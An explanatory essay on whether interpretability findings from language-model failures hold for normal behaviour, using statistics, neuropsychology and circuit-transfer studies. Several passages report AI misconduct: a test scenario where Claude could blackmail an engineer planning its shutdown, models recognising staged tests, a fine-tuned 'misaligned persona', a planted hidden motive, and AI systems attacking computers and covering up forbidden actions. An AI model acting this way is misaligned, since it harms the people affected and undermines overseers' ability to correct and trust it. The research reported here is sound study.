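# Whether interpretability findings from AI failures hold for normal operation

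## What interpretability researchers look for, and why they study failures

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with behavioural study, which looks only at which outputs follow which inputs. Much of the work on language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, starts from cases in which the model goes wrong, such as when it invents a fact, follows a manipulative prompt, cheats in a test, or breaks down after a researcher switches part of it off. The researcher then finds a mechanism inside the model that accounts for the error. How much such a study can teach about a model in daily use depends on whether the same mechanism also operates when the model behaves normally.

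Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic language model, sometimes answered an English question in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, studied five such conversations with a tool that turns the model's internal numbers into English text. In each one, the text referred to the reply's language well before the first foreign word. In the Russian case, it repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker writing in English. The conversation mentioned vodka, which might have explained the Russian, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not.

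This explanation of the error is fairly convincing, but it leaves open what happens in the far larger number of conversations where an English question gets an English answer. The model may guess every user's first language, with the guess usually too weak to change the reply. Or the faulty data may have created a small, separate mechanism that stays inactive until particular cues trigger it. Five transcripts of failures would look much the same in either case.

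### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. The list has thousands of entries in a large model, but *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field from Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example with three. In the example, a researcher runs the network on various texts about cats, averages the activations and gets (0.8, 0, 0.35). An arrow from zero to that point is a direction in the space of possible activations and a candidate for the network's "cat" feature.

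A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that represents some property of the text or task. Researchers mostly look for directions because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature should not only correlate with a concept but also change the related behaviour when researchers raise or lower it.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The simplest probe multiplies a new activation by the cat direction, entry by entry, and adds up the results. An activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) scores 0.56 + 0 + 0.105, or 0.665, while (0, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.035, and any cut-off between the two scores will separate them. A probe that works shows that the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it, and researchers can find out whether it does only by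 intervening.

Probes also require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a small network that learns a large dictionary of features from many activations and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers then have to work out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it, which is difficult. The guide on Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" in a very small model. Such a feature might actually respond to any vaguely religious or awestruck text, or to text with no logical connection to the label.

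The tool in the Russian case was a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from the description alone. The pair is trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations. Their introductory example comes from ordinary behaviour. The model is writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and at the line break, before the model starts the second line, the NLA's description already mentions "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in that description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became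 the most common endings.

NLA descriptions also contain made-up details. One description for the couplet quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check their findings with other methods.

### Circuits, ablation and the faithfulness score

Features are what a model represents, and a circuit is a subset of its components and connections that researchers say carries out a task. In one much-studied case, a competent model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The proposed circuit consists of a few dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others favour the name that occurs once.

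To test such a proposal, researchers use ablation. They remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some other input. If the model stops preferring "Mary" when a certain head is gone, the head mattered. To test a whole circuit they turn this round, ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. The usual score is faithfulness, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines, in slightly different notation, as

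f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of the behaviour averaged over a set of inputs, such as the margin by which the model scores "Mary" above "John". G is the full model, C is the circuit running with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose the margin is 4 for the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3 for the circuit. Then f = (3 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.75, so the circuit reproduces three quarters of the behaviour.

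A faithfulness score can exceed 1, because parts of a model can work against a behaviour, and a circuit that leaves those parts out will show more of the behaviour than the whole model does. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit for one kind of garden-path sentence (a sentence that invites a wrong first reading) scored 3.48. The score also depends on the ablation method and the dataset, not just the circuit. Ablation methods differ between studies. According to the table of methods in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), the best-known study of the Mary-and-John task substituted averages, while several others substituted values from altered prompts. Changing the dataset can matter even within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) contains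 pairs of task variants where, on each variant, the other variant's circuit does markedly worse than the variant's own.

High faithfulness means that the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the model may not depend on it. To test for dependence, researchers measure completeness by ablating the circuit and seeing what remains. A circuit can score well on faithfulness and poorly on completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits of 20 neurons for predicting the next word in 16 short children's-story prompts. Fourteen of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but removing the circuit cut the probability of the predicted word to a fifth or less in only 11. For some prompts, other routes through the model supported the same word.

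### Three sorts of failure case

A failure case is an input or run on which a model errs or misbehaves. Ordinary behaviour is what the model does, with its internals unaltered, on a representative sample of the inputs it receives in use. How much a failure case differs from ordinary behaviour depends a good deal on where the failure came from.

Some failures occur without anyone inducing them. Claude has answered in Russian, for example, when nobody was trying to make it do so or had altered its activations. Such failures are the closest to ordinary behaviour, but researchers notice them only because they look strange, so the sample has a selection bias.

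Testers elicit other failures by giving the model an unusual input, without changing its internals. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026), lists gibberish, "glitch tokens" that trigger bizarre output, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) as material on which interpretability findings still need checking. Safety tests also use this approach. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and learns something it could use to blackmail the engineer.

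A model may treat a staged scenario as staged, which can affect the results. In blackmail runs where Claude behaved well and wrote nothing about a test, NLA descriptions still contained phrases such as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". It isn't obvious which way this biases the results. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better because they were being tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained somewhat informative.

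Researchers cause the remaining failures themselves, by ablation or by training. In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model then proposed robbing a bank. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a feature that was more active in models damaged in this way, and named it a "misaligned persona". Turning it up made the misconduct worse, and turning it down suppressed it. Researchers also build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, to test their methods. Anthropic made one from Claude Haiku 3.5, with a hidden motive that led it, among other things, to put chocolate in every recipe. Because researchers planted the fault, they know what their methods should find, but the model they study is no longer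 the one people use.

### Why failures attract study

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) gave the classic argument for studying things under strain. A bridge in normal service is simply a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials only when someone overloads it. More generally, anything well adapted to its task behaves as the task requires, so watching it succeed teaches us mostly about the task. A weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock show the same time. Similarly, a correct sum from a language model is compatible with any method of adding, whereas a sum that is wrong by exactly ten suggests a slip in carrying.

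Simon, however, said only that strain reveals the parts of the inner structure that limit performance. An engineer who knows where a bridge gives way does not necessarily know how it distributes the weight of ordinary traffic. Failures may reveal even less about how a language model normally works. A bridge carries ordinary traffic and excessive loads on the same steel, but a language model can use different components for different inputs, so a strange prompt may activate parts that ordinary prompts leave idle.

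Researchers also study failures for a practical reason. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work likely to help safety within about 18 months. AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey sees a growing need for forensic investigation and root-cause analysis, such as the company's inquiries into incidents in 2026. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering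 to solving problems directly.

Finding a mechanism that operates only in the failure is enough for forensic work, since the investigator wants to know why the model acted as it did on that occasion. But Lindsey also wants interpretability to catch misconduct as it happens and to anticipate how training will shape later models, and both uses need findings that apply beyond the case studied.

### Three claims that one failure study may seem to support

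When a study finds a mechanism behind a failure, readers may take the finding to support any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

The weakest claim is the *existence claim*, that the mechanism exists in the model. For Claude's Russian reply, it would be that the model represents the user's supposed first language and that this representation can determine the language of the answer. Failure cases alone can establish such a claim if the researcher intervenes on the mechanism as well as reading it. OpenAI's steering of the persona feature is good evidence that the mechanism exists in the retrained model. An existence claim doesn't imply that the mechanism is the only one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a single direction that can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, and point out that other structures involved in refusal may remain undiscovered.

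The *activity claim* is that the mechanism is active in ordinary behaviour. Failure transcripts alone cannot establish this, however many there are, because they don't show ordinary behaviour. Anthropic's figures on test awareness show how much activity can differ between tests and ordinary use. NLA descriptions showed signs that the model had recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and 16 per cent of the time in a test for destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1 per cent on real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Nobody can check whether these descriptions match what the model registered, but the contrast is large, and someone who had seen only the test transcripts would have badly overestimated how often the representation is active in ordinary use.

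The strongest claim is the *share claim*, that the mechanism causes a substantial share of ordinary behaviour. Showing that the mechanism is active is not enough, since a model can compute something and make no further use of it. Researchers have to intervene on ordinary inputs, for example by removing the first-language representation in everyday English conversations and measuring how often the reply changes, and by how much. What counts as substantial depends on the purpose, so reporting the measured effect is more useful than calling it substantial. A small effect is hard to interpret, because other mechanisms may take over when the usual one is removed, as seems to have happened for some of the children's-story prompts. The rabbit experiment shows the model using a plan in ordinary behaviour, but only for one couplet, and it does not estimate how much of the model's verse is produced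 that way.

When researchers cause a failure by training a model, even the claim that the mechanism exists applies at first only to the altered model. The training may have strengthened an existing mechanism or created a new one, and researchers have to look for it in the original model to find out which.

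## What can be inferred from abnormal cases: the argument from statistics and neuropsychology

Doctors and neuropsychologists were reasoning from abnormal cases to normal ones long before language models existed, and they know a good deal about how this reasoning goes wrong. Statisticians and epidemiologists have studied the errors that come from selecting cases by their outcomes, a problem that affects even failures nobody induced. Neuropsychologists, who work with brain-injured patients, have also had to consider that a damaged system may no longer work as the normal one does.

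### Choosing cases by their outcome

A study of failures selects runs by their outcome. It can easily measure what proportion of failures have a certain feature active, but readers usually want to know what proportion of runs with that feature active end in failure. That depends on how common failures are among all runs.

Suppose a model fails in 10 of 10,000 runs. A feature is active in 9 of those failures and in about 500 (5 per cent) of the other runs.

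| | Feature active | Feature inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Normal runs | 500 | 9,490 | 9,990 |

A researcher who compares the 10 failures with 10 randomly drawn normal runs will find the feature active in 9 of the failures and, on average, 0.5 of the normal runs. In this balanced sample, about 95 per cent of the runs with the feature active are failures (9 out of 9.5), so the feature appears to predict failure reliably. In the whole population of 10,000 runs, the feature is active in 509, and only 9 of those fail, or about 1.8 per cent. The model is the same in both calculations, but the researcher's choice of sample raised the failure rate from 0.1 per cent to 50 per cent.

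The feature is still informative, since a run is about 168 times as likely to fail when it is active as when it is not (9 in 509 against 1 in 9,491). But 500 of the 509 runs where it is active do not fail, so it probably represents something other than failure. If the failures were replies in the wrong language, for example, the feature might represent a guess that the user is not a native speaker, which is an ordinary thing for a model to compute. Someone who had seen only the failures could easily have named the feature after them.

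The activity claim is true in this example, but only the 5 per cent figure, which comes from the normal runs, supports it. Even the full table does not settle the share claim, because settling it would require intervening on the 500 normal runs where the feature is active.

Selecting only failures can also create associations that don't exist across all of the model's runs. Suppose a model misreads the request in 10 per cent of runs and, independently, loses track of the conversation in 10 per cent. A run fails if either fault occurs, and only then. In 10,000 runs, both faults occur in 100, misreading alone in 900, losing track alone in 900, and neither in 8,100. Across all runs, misreading is equally common whether or not the model has lost track.

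Among the 1,900 failures, the model lost track in 1,000 and also misread the request in 100 of those, still 10 per cent. In the other 900 it kept track but always misread the request, because otherwise the run wouldn't have failed. The correlation between the two faults, which was zero across all runs, is −0.9 among the failures. A researcher who read only the failures would see two mechanisms that rarely occur together, and might conclude that one suppresses the other.

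Epidemiologists call this collider bias. It is weaker when failures have other causes. If a third, unrelated fault also makes 10 per cent of runs fail, the correlation is about −0.43. Including normal runs also reduces the bias. With the original two faults and one normal run for every failure, the correlation is still −0.22, and it reaches zero only when normal runs are weighted by how often they actually occur. The bias undermines conclusions about how mechanisms relate to each other when the model is behaving normally, but it does not affect the existence claim, since both faults are real and both cause failures.

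### Clear cases and healthy controls

In the first example, the 90 per cent and the 5 per cent were correct, and only the mix of cases was misleading. Medical researchers have found that such percentages can also change with the choice of patients. Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, give the example of carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance that doctors measure in the blood. Levels were high in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower in healthy people, so the test seemed promising for diagnosis and perhaps for screening. But "almost any test can distinguish the healthy from the severely affected," as Jaeschke and colleagues write. When other researchers tried this one on people with earlier cancers, and on people with other cancers or bowel disorders that a doctor might confuse with the disease, its accuracy fell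 sharply, and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis.

A study with too narrow a range of patients, or of people without the disease, can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* traces this idea, called spectrum bias, to Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978). Very sick patients are easy to detect, so the test misses few of them, and very healthy controls have few of the conditions that cause false alarms.

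Estimates of the bias usually rely on the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive divided by the odds that a person without it does. For the feature in the table above, it is 9/1 divided by 500/9,490, or about 171. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of 184 studies found that case-control designs, which recruit patients and controls separately, overestimated performance about threefold compared with designs that recruit one group and then find out who is ill.

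Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) later analysed a larger set of 487 studies of medical tests and found odds ratios 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. However, only five studies had that design, and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, which is compatible with no inflation. The five came from two groups, one on a blood test for infection, where the overestimate was severe, and one on a questionnaire about alcohol, where it was much smaller. Other case-control designs showed almost no average inflation (1.1, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.4). It seems safe to say that comparing clear cases with healthy controls can badly exaggerate a test's accuracy, but there is no standard correction for this.

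Rutjes and colleagues had firmer results for two practices with smaller effects. Odds ratios were 1.5 times as high in studies that did not take patients consecutively, and 1.6 times as high in studies that gathered their data after the fact. Transcripts of model failures are often collected in both these ways, since one person saves something odd and another goes back to it later. Selection can also lower odds ratios. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test found odds ratios about half as high as studies that chose patients by their symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues suspect that doctors don't test the obvious cases. An interpretability team that sees only the failures nobody else could explain might likewise underestimate how well a feature tracks failure in general.

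Researchers who study language models tend to compare obvious failures with bland normal cases. They notice an answer written entirely in Russian but probably overlook one oddly foreign phrase in an English answer, and the easiest control is a bland English conversation. A stricter matched control would be a conversation with the same hints that the user speaks Russian, but where the model answered in English. If the feature is just as active there, it may represent the hints and have little to do with the error. Bland controls also tend to make a mechanism look rarer in ordinary behaviour than it is, so spectrum bias affects the activity claim even when a study includes normal runs.

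### How well-chosen controls help

Selecting cases by outcome is still a respectable method, and it may be the only practical one when the outcome is rare. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tested it on 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a clot in a deep vein of the leg. Every patient had a blood test, called D-dimer, and an ultrasound scan, which was used to establish whether they had a clot. The scans found clots in 289 patients. The blood test was abnormal in 271 of them and in 621 of the other 1,006 patients, so 30 per cent of patients with an abnormal result had a clot.

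The researchers then simulated a smaller dataset by keeping all 289 patients with clots and drawing 289 controls at random from the 1,006 without. They repeated the draw 100 times, and on average about 178 of the controls had an abnormal test. Without correction, such a sample would suggest that 60 per cent of patients with an abnormal test had a clot (271 out of 449). But each control represents 1,006/289, or 3.48, patients in the full group, and multiplying the 178 by 3.48 brings the figure back to 30 per cent. In the language-model example, each normal run in the balanced sample represents 999 runs. A balanced sample contains, on average, half a normal run with the feature active, which becomes about 500 runs after weighting and restores the 1.8 per cent.

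The odds ratio doesn't need this correction. *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies* gives it as ad/bc, where a and b are the numbers of cases with and without the suspected cause, and c and d are the corresponding numbers for people without the outcome. Sampling only a fraction of the people without the outcome shrinks c and d in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change, apart from chance variation.

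All this works because Biesheuvel and colleagues drew cases and controls from one group and knew its size. Without the size, a researcher can still estimate the odds ratio but not the probability of failure. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a chapter from a course on medical evidence, warns against calculating such probabilities from cases and controls that were sampled separately. A developer with complete logs of a model's use can follow Biesheuvel and colleagues' method, but an outsider with a dozen published transcripts can't, because nobody outside the company knows how many uneventful conversations there were.

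Researchers also have to decide whom the controls should represent. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* explains that drawing controls from people without the outcome estimates a ratio of odds, whereas drawing them from the whole population, cases included, estimates a ratio of risks. The choice makes little difference for the feature in the first example, where the odds ratio is 171 and the risk ratio is 168, but it matters a great deal for the common failures in the second. Misreading the request always leads to failure there, so the odds ratio is infinite, but the risk ratio is only ten because 10 per cent of the runs without a misreading also fail.

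Proper controls can therefore establish that a mechanism is associated with failure, and the normal runs among them show how often it is active in ordinary behaviour. A small sample can miss this activity: if a feature is active in 5 per cent of normal runs, about six in ten samples of 10 normal controls would include no run in which it is active.

### Inferring normal cognition from brain damage

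Good sampling does not help if the model that failed works differently from the one people use. Neuropsychologists have long faced a similar problem, because they study normal thinking through people with brain injuries. Caramazza's much-discussed *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986), which builds on a 1984 paper, sets out three assumptions needed to infer normal cognition from these patients. The first, which Caramazza called fractionation, is that the mind consists of separate components and that an injury can impair some and spare others. The second is that people share the same basic mental design, since otherwise a patient would reveal nothing about anyone else. The third, transparency, is that the injured system is the normal system with a local change and no new operations.

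Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, set the argument out in symbols before attacking it. Call the normal system M, the damage L and the damaged system M\*. The researcher observes impaired performance and infers M\* from it. If

M\* = M + L

then a researcher who can work out what the damage did can also work back to M. Transparency is what makes this arithmetic legitimate. If the patient's brain has developed new ways of doing the task, or if its healthy parts have started to work differently, M\* contains things that M never had, and taking away L does not give M.

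Kosslyn and Intriligator called the transparency assumption "patently false". Most connections between areas of the cortex run in both directions, so damage to one area changes the input to others. Damage can also send spurious signals into healthy tissue, or leave a patient with too little capacity for any demanding task, whatever component the task uses. There was also evidence that brains sometimes reorganise after injury. Caramazza had acknowledged that reorganisation would be fatal to the method, but argued that the assumptions should be judged by whether they led to real insights in practice. Kosslyn and Intriligator answered that it is hard to tell an insight from a plausible story without independent evidence, such as a computational model or facts about the brain.

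Their main example is RV, a patient with a lesion in the left frontal lobe. A scan also showed low activity in a region further back that helps to encode shapes, while the areas that encode locations seemed unaffected. RV had to compare shapes made by filling in cells of a four-by-five grid, and took longer as the shapes became more complex, which healthy people did not. When the researchers removed the grid lines, the effect of complexity disappeared.

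Kosslyn and Intriligator proposed that RV was encoding each shape as a list of the locations of its filled cells, which takes longer when there are more cells and needs a grid to define them. In healthy people the ordinary shape route finishes before this location route, whose result goes unused, but RV's shape route had become so slow that the location route finished first. The obvious explanation by subtraction is that RV had lost part of a component for detecting lines and corners, and the grid lines overloaded what was left. But RV did not become faster overall when the lines were gone. And when the researchers scattered random marks over shapes without a grid, which should also have overloaded a weak line detector, the effect of complexity did not return.

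Kosslyn and Intriligator say that other accounts are possible. If this account is right, the location route exists in healthy people and may well be active when they look at the grid, but it plays no part in how they normally compare the shapes. A researcher who took RV's method to be the normal one would have found a real mechanism but overestimated its importance. Ablation in a language model might mislead in a similar way, by exposing a backup that the intact model doesn't rely on.

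Besides transparency, critics have questioned the inference from double dissociations to separate components. In a double dissociation, one patient loses one ability and keeps another, while a second patient shows the reverse pattern. Neuropsychologists have often relied on such cases, but Chater and Ganis (1991) argued that a double dissociation implies little about the structure of the underlying system, and that researchers need neurobiological data as well.

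A patient's errors still count as evidence about the normal system. Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, also rejected the idea that the undamaged parts carry on as before, but still aimed to learn about normal minds from patients. Farah examined selective problems with knowledge of living things, shifting visual attention and recognising faces. In all three cases, Farah reached a more plausible account of the normal system by assuming that its parts interact and share the processing. On this view, the researcher builds a model of the whole system, damages it, and checks whether it goes wrong as the patients do. This takes more work than subtraction, and the conclusion is only as good as the model.

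Subtraction may also work for some systems. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* reports on JB, a patient with a selective deficit in short-term memory for speech sounds, and concludes that subtraction is valid for at least that system. The researchers left open whether it is valid for other abilities, such as those involving meaning, and argued for studying patients and healthy people together. The dispute is best settled one system at a time, and there is no reason to expect one answer for all language models either.

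Transparency applies differently to different failures of a language model. When Claude answers in Russian without anyone having altered it, there is no damage to subtract, and the main concern is the selection problem. When researchers ablate a component, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed, so it can't relearn the task as a patient might. But the remaining components may receive inputs that never occurred in training. Transparency is least secure when researchers retrain the model, because retraining changes the weights themselves.

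### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Researchers cannot check most inferences from brain damage against the truth, because nobody fully knows how a healthy brain works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other researchers had used microscope photographs to work out how all 3,510 of its transistors connect, which made an exact simulation possible. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

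"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385, about one in nine, mattered for some games but not others. Removing some of these stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that the part was specialized for that one task.

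The chip's transistors are not specific to any one game, even when removing one stops only a single game from starting. They carry out simple operations, such as parts of binary addition, and one game happens to need an operation at start-up that another does not. Jonas and Kording called the finding that some transistors were essential to only one game "grossly misleading" and thought it unlikely to extend to other games. They suggested that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, because a failure would then have pointed to that operation.

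The experiment shows that interventions, which usually count as the strongest evidence in interpretability, can be misinterpreted. The removals did stop the games, so they prove that each of those transistors matters to starting the game. The mistake is to describe a transistor's function as "needed for Donkey Kong", which is a fact about one task and reveals little about the transistor's other work in the chip. The test was also coarse because the researchers simulated only the start of each game, so a transistor whose loss would have spoiled something later in play could have counted among the 1,565 with no effect.

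Passive recording also misled the researchers. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although the researchers knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. The pattern probably reflected differences between stages of the game. A probe on a language model can fail in the same way, by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest.

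A chip designed by a small team of engineers is an imperfect guide to a network that learned from text. Jonas and Kording cautioned against generalising from processors to brains, which have far more redundancy. Nearly half the chip's transistors were indispensable to all three games, and a large language model is unlikely to be so fragile. But greater redundancy probably makes the inference harder, because backups can hide what a component normally does.

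Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, found the same weakness in research on language models. They wrote that many studies locate a component that affects a behaviour and treat this as an explanation, without working out what the component does. For example, earlier work on factual recall had located layers that carry a fact, but a later study showed that knowing the location did not mean researchers could edit the fact by changing those layers. Vilas and colleagues recommend combining an account of the task, a step-by-step procedure for doing it, and evidence of which components carry out each step. A researcher who has explained a failure this way can predict what the same components should do on ordinary inputs, and then test the prediction.

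### What a single case can prove

The objections above do not affect conclusions that need only one case. Caramazza (1986) argued for studying single patients, and the reasoning is sound if people do share the same basic mental design. One patient who can do something that a theory rules out is enough to refute the theory. Kosslyn and Intriligator fully accepted this use of patients, which they called weak cognitive neuropsychology. In this version, evidence from patients constrains theories that also rest on other evidence. They objected only to the strong version, which tries to infer the structure of the normal mind directly from patterns of impairment.

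Researchers who study language models have one advantage over neuropsychologists. The assumption of a shared design holds exactly for unaltered copies of a released model, because they all have the same weights. A single failure, studied with a well-controlled intervention, can therefore prove the existence claim for every such copy. It can also refute a general claim about the model, such as the claim that it never represents a user's nationality.

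## Experiments on whether a mechanism found on some inputs transfers to others

One well-controlled intervention can prove that a mechanism exists in a model, but it doesn't show how many other inputs the model handles the same way. Several groups have measured this by finding a mechanism on one set of inputs and testing it on another. Most chose tasks their models do well, so their results give a baseline for findings from failures. If mechanisms behind correct answers often don't transfer to other correct answers, there is no obvious reason to expect mechanisms behind errors to transfer more often.

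### The Mary-and-John circuit on altered prompts

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. The circuit's 26 attention heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. When the other heads were ablated, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's margin for "Mary" over "John".

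This description implies a weakness, because if both names occur twice, the second step discards both. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the milk. The model then ranked the wrong name higher in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra length did not cause the errors. Here an account of ordinary behaviour correctly predicted a failure, which is the reverse of using failures to learn about ordinary behaviour. The account did not explain why the model still ranked the right name higher in the other 77 per cent of cases.

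Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the original circuit on prompts where "John" occurred twice and "Mary" occurred two or three times. The full model's margin for the right name fell from 3.48 on the original prompts to 2.12 with two Marys and 1.23 with three. The circuit should have failed on the new prompts, but it outperformed the full model on them, with margins of 2.72 and 3.17, compared with 3.12 on the original prompts. Its faithfulness, measured as the circuit's margin divided by the model's, therefore rose from 0.90 to 1.29 and 2.59.

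The circuit always got the answer right because of how it was tested. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John", since no other name occurs twice in the original prompts. The test ablates every connection outside the circuit, so those heads had no information about the second "Mary", and the circuit always suppressed "John". In the full model, several of the same heads divided their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

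Nainani and colleagues then searched for a new circuit on each kind of altered prompt. Both new circuits contained all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original. The circuit for prompts with two Marys had 10 extra connections and the circuit for prompts with three had 20, which carried information from the additional mentions. The new circuits reproduced 76 to 80 per cent of the model's margin. The components transferred completely, but the three-step description did not, because it has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. The model's choice depended partly on word order, and it did better when the right answer came first. Anyone who claims that a mechanism transfers should therefore specify whether they mean the components or the account of what those components do.

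### How often circuits transfer within a task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao measured transfer on a larger scale, using four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, addition, continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "the medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then completes a sentence about one of the boxes. They studied GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it did reasonably well.

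The researchers wrote 32 variants of the tasks, changing the number of items, the sentence structure or the kind of name. In one variant, Mary and John became "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 more to test it. Each circuit consisted of the 5 per cent of the model's connections with the largest estimated effects. They ran each circuit on the other variants. A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. Across the three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants that differed in only one respect.

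| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs (32 per cent) transferred in both directions. Counting each direction separately is also useful, because a researcher usually has one circuit and wants to know whether it holds elsewhere. By that count, 172 of 272 transfers (63 per cent) succeeded. Neither figure is a general rate for language models, because entity binding, which had the most variants, supplied 101 of the pairs, and results varied greatly between tasks. Every circuit for repeated sequences transferred, while most of the Mary-and-John pairs failed in at least one direction.

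The most striking loss of faithfulness was in entity binding on Qwen2.5, with lists of eight boxes. On prompts about the eighth box, the circuit found on those prompts had a faithfulness of 0.93, but the circuit found on prompts about the first box scored only 0.27. (The main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the detailed results give 0.80.) The first-box circuit transferred fairly well to boxes two to seven, scoring between 0.68 and 0.89, so testing it only on those positions would have given no warning of the drop at the eighth.

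Four of the seven pairs that transferred in neither direction were versions of the Mary-and-John task. Three of those four differed only in using letters instead of names, which most people would call the same task, and transfer failed in all three models. In GPT-2, the circuit found with ordinary names scored 0.56 on "Person X" prompts, where their own circuit scored 0.83. The "Person X" circuit scored 0.60 on prompts with ordinary names, where their own circuit scored 0.73. The two circuits shared 30 per cent of their combined connections, compared with under 3 per cent for two random circuits of that size and 58 per cent for circuits found on separate halves of a single variant.

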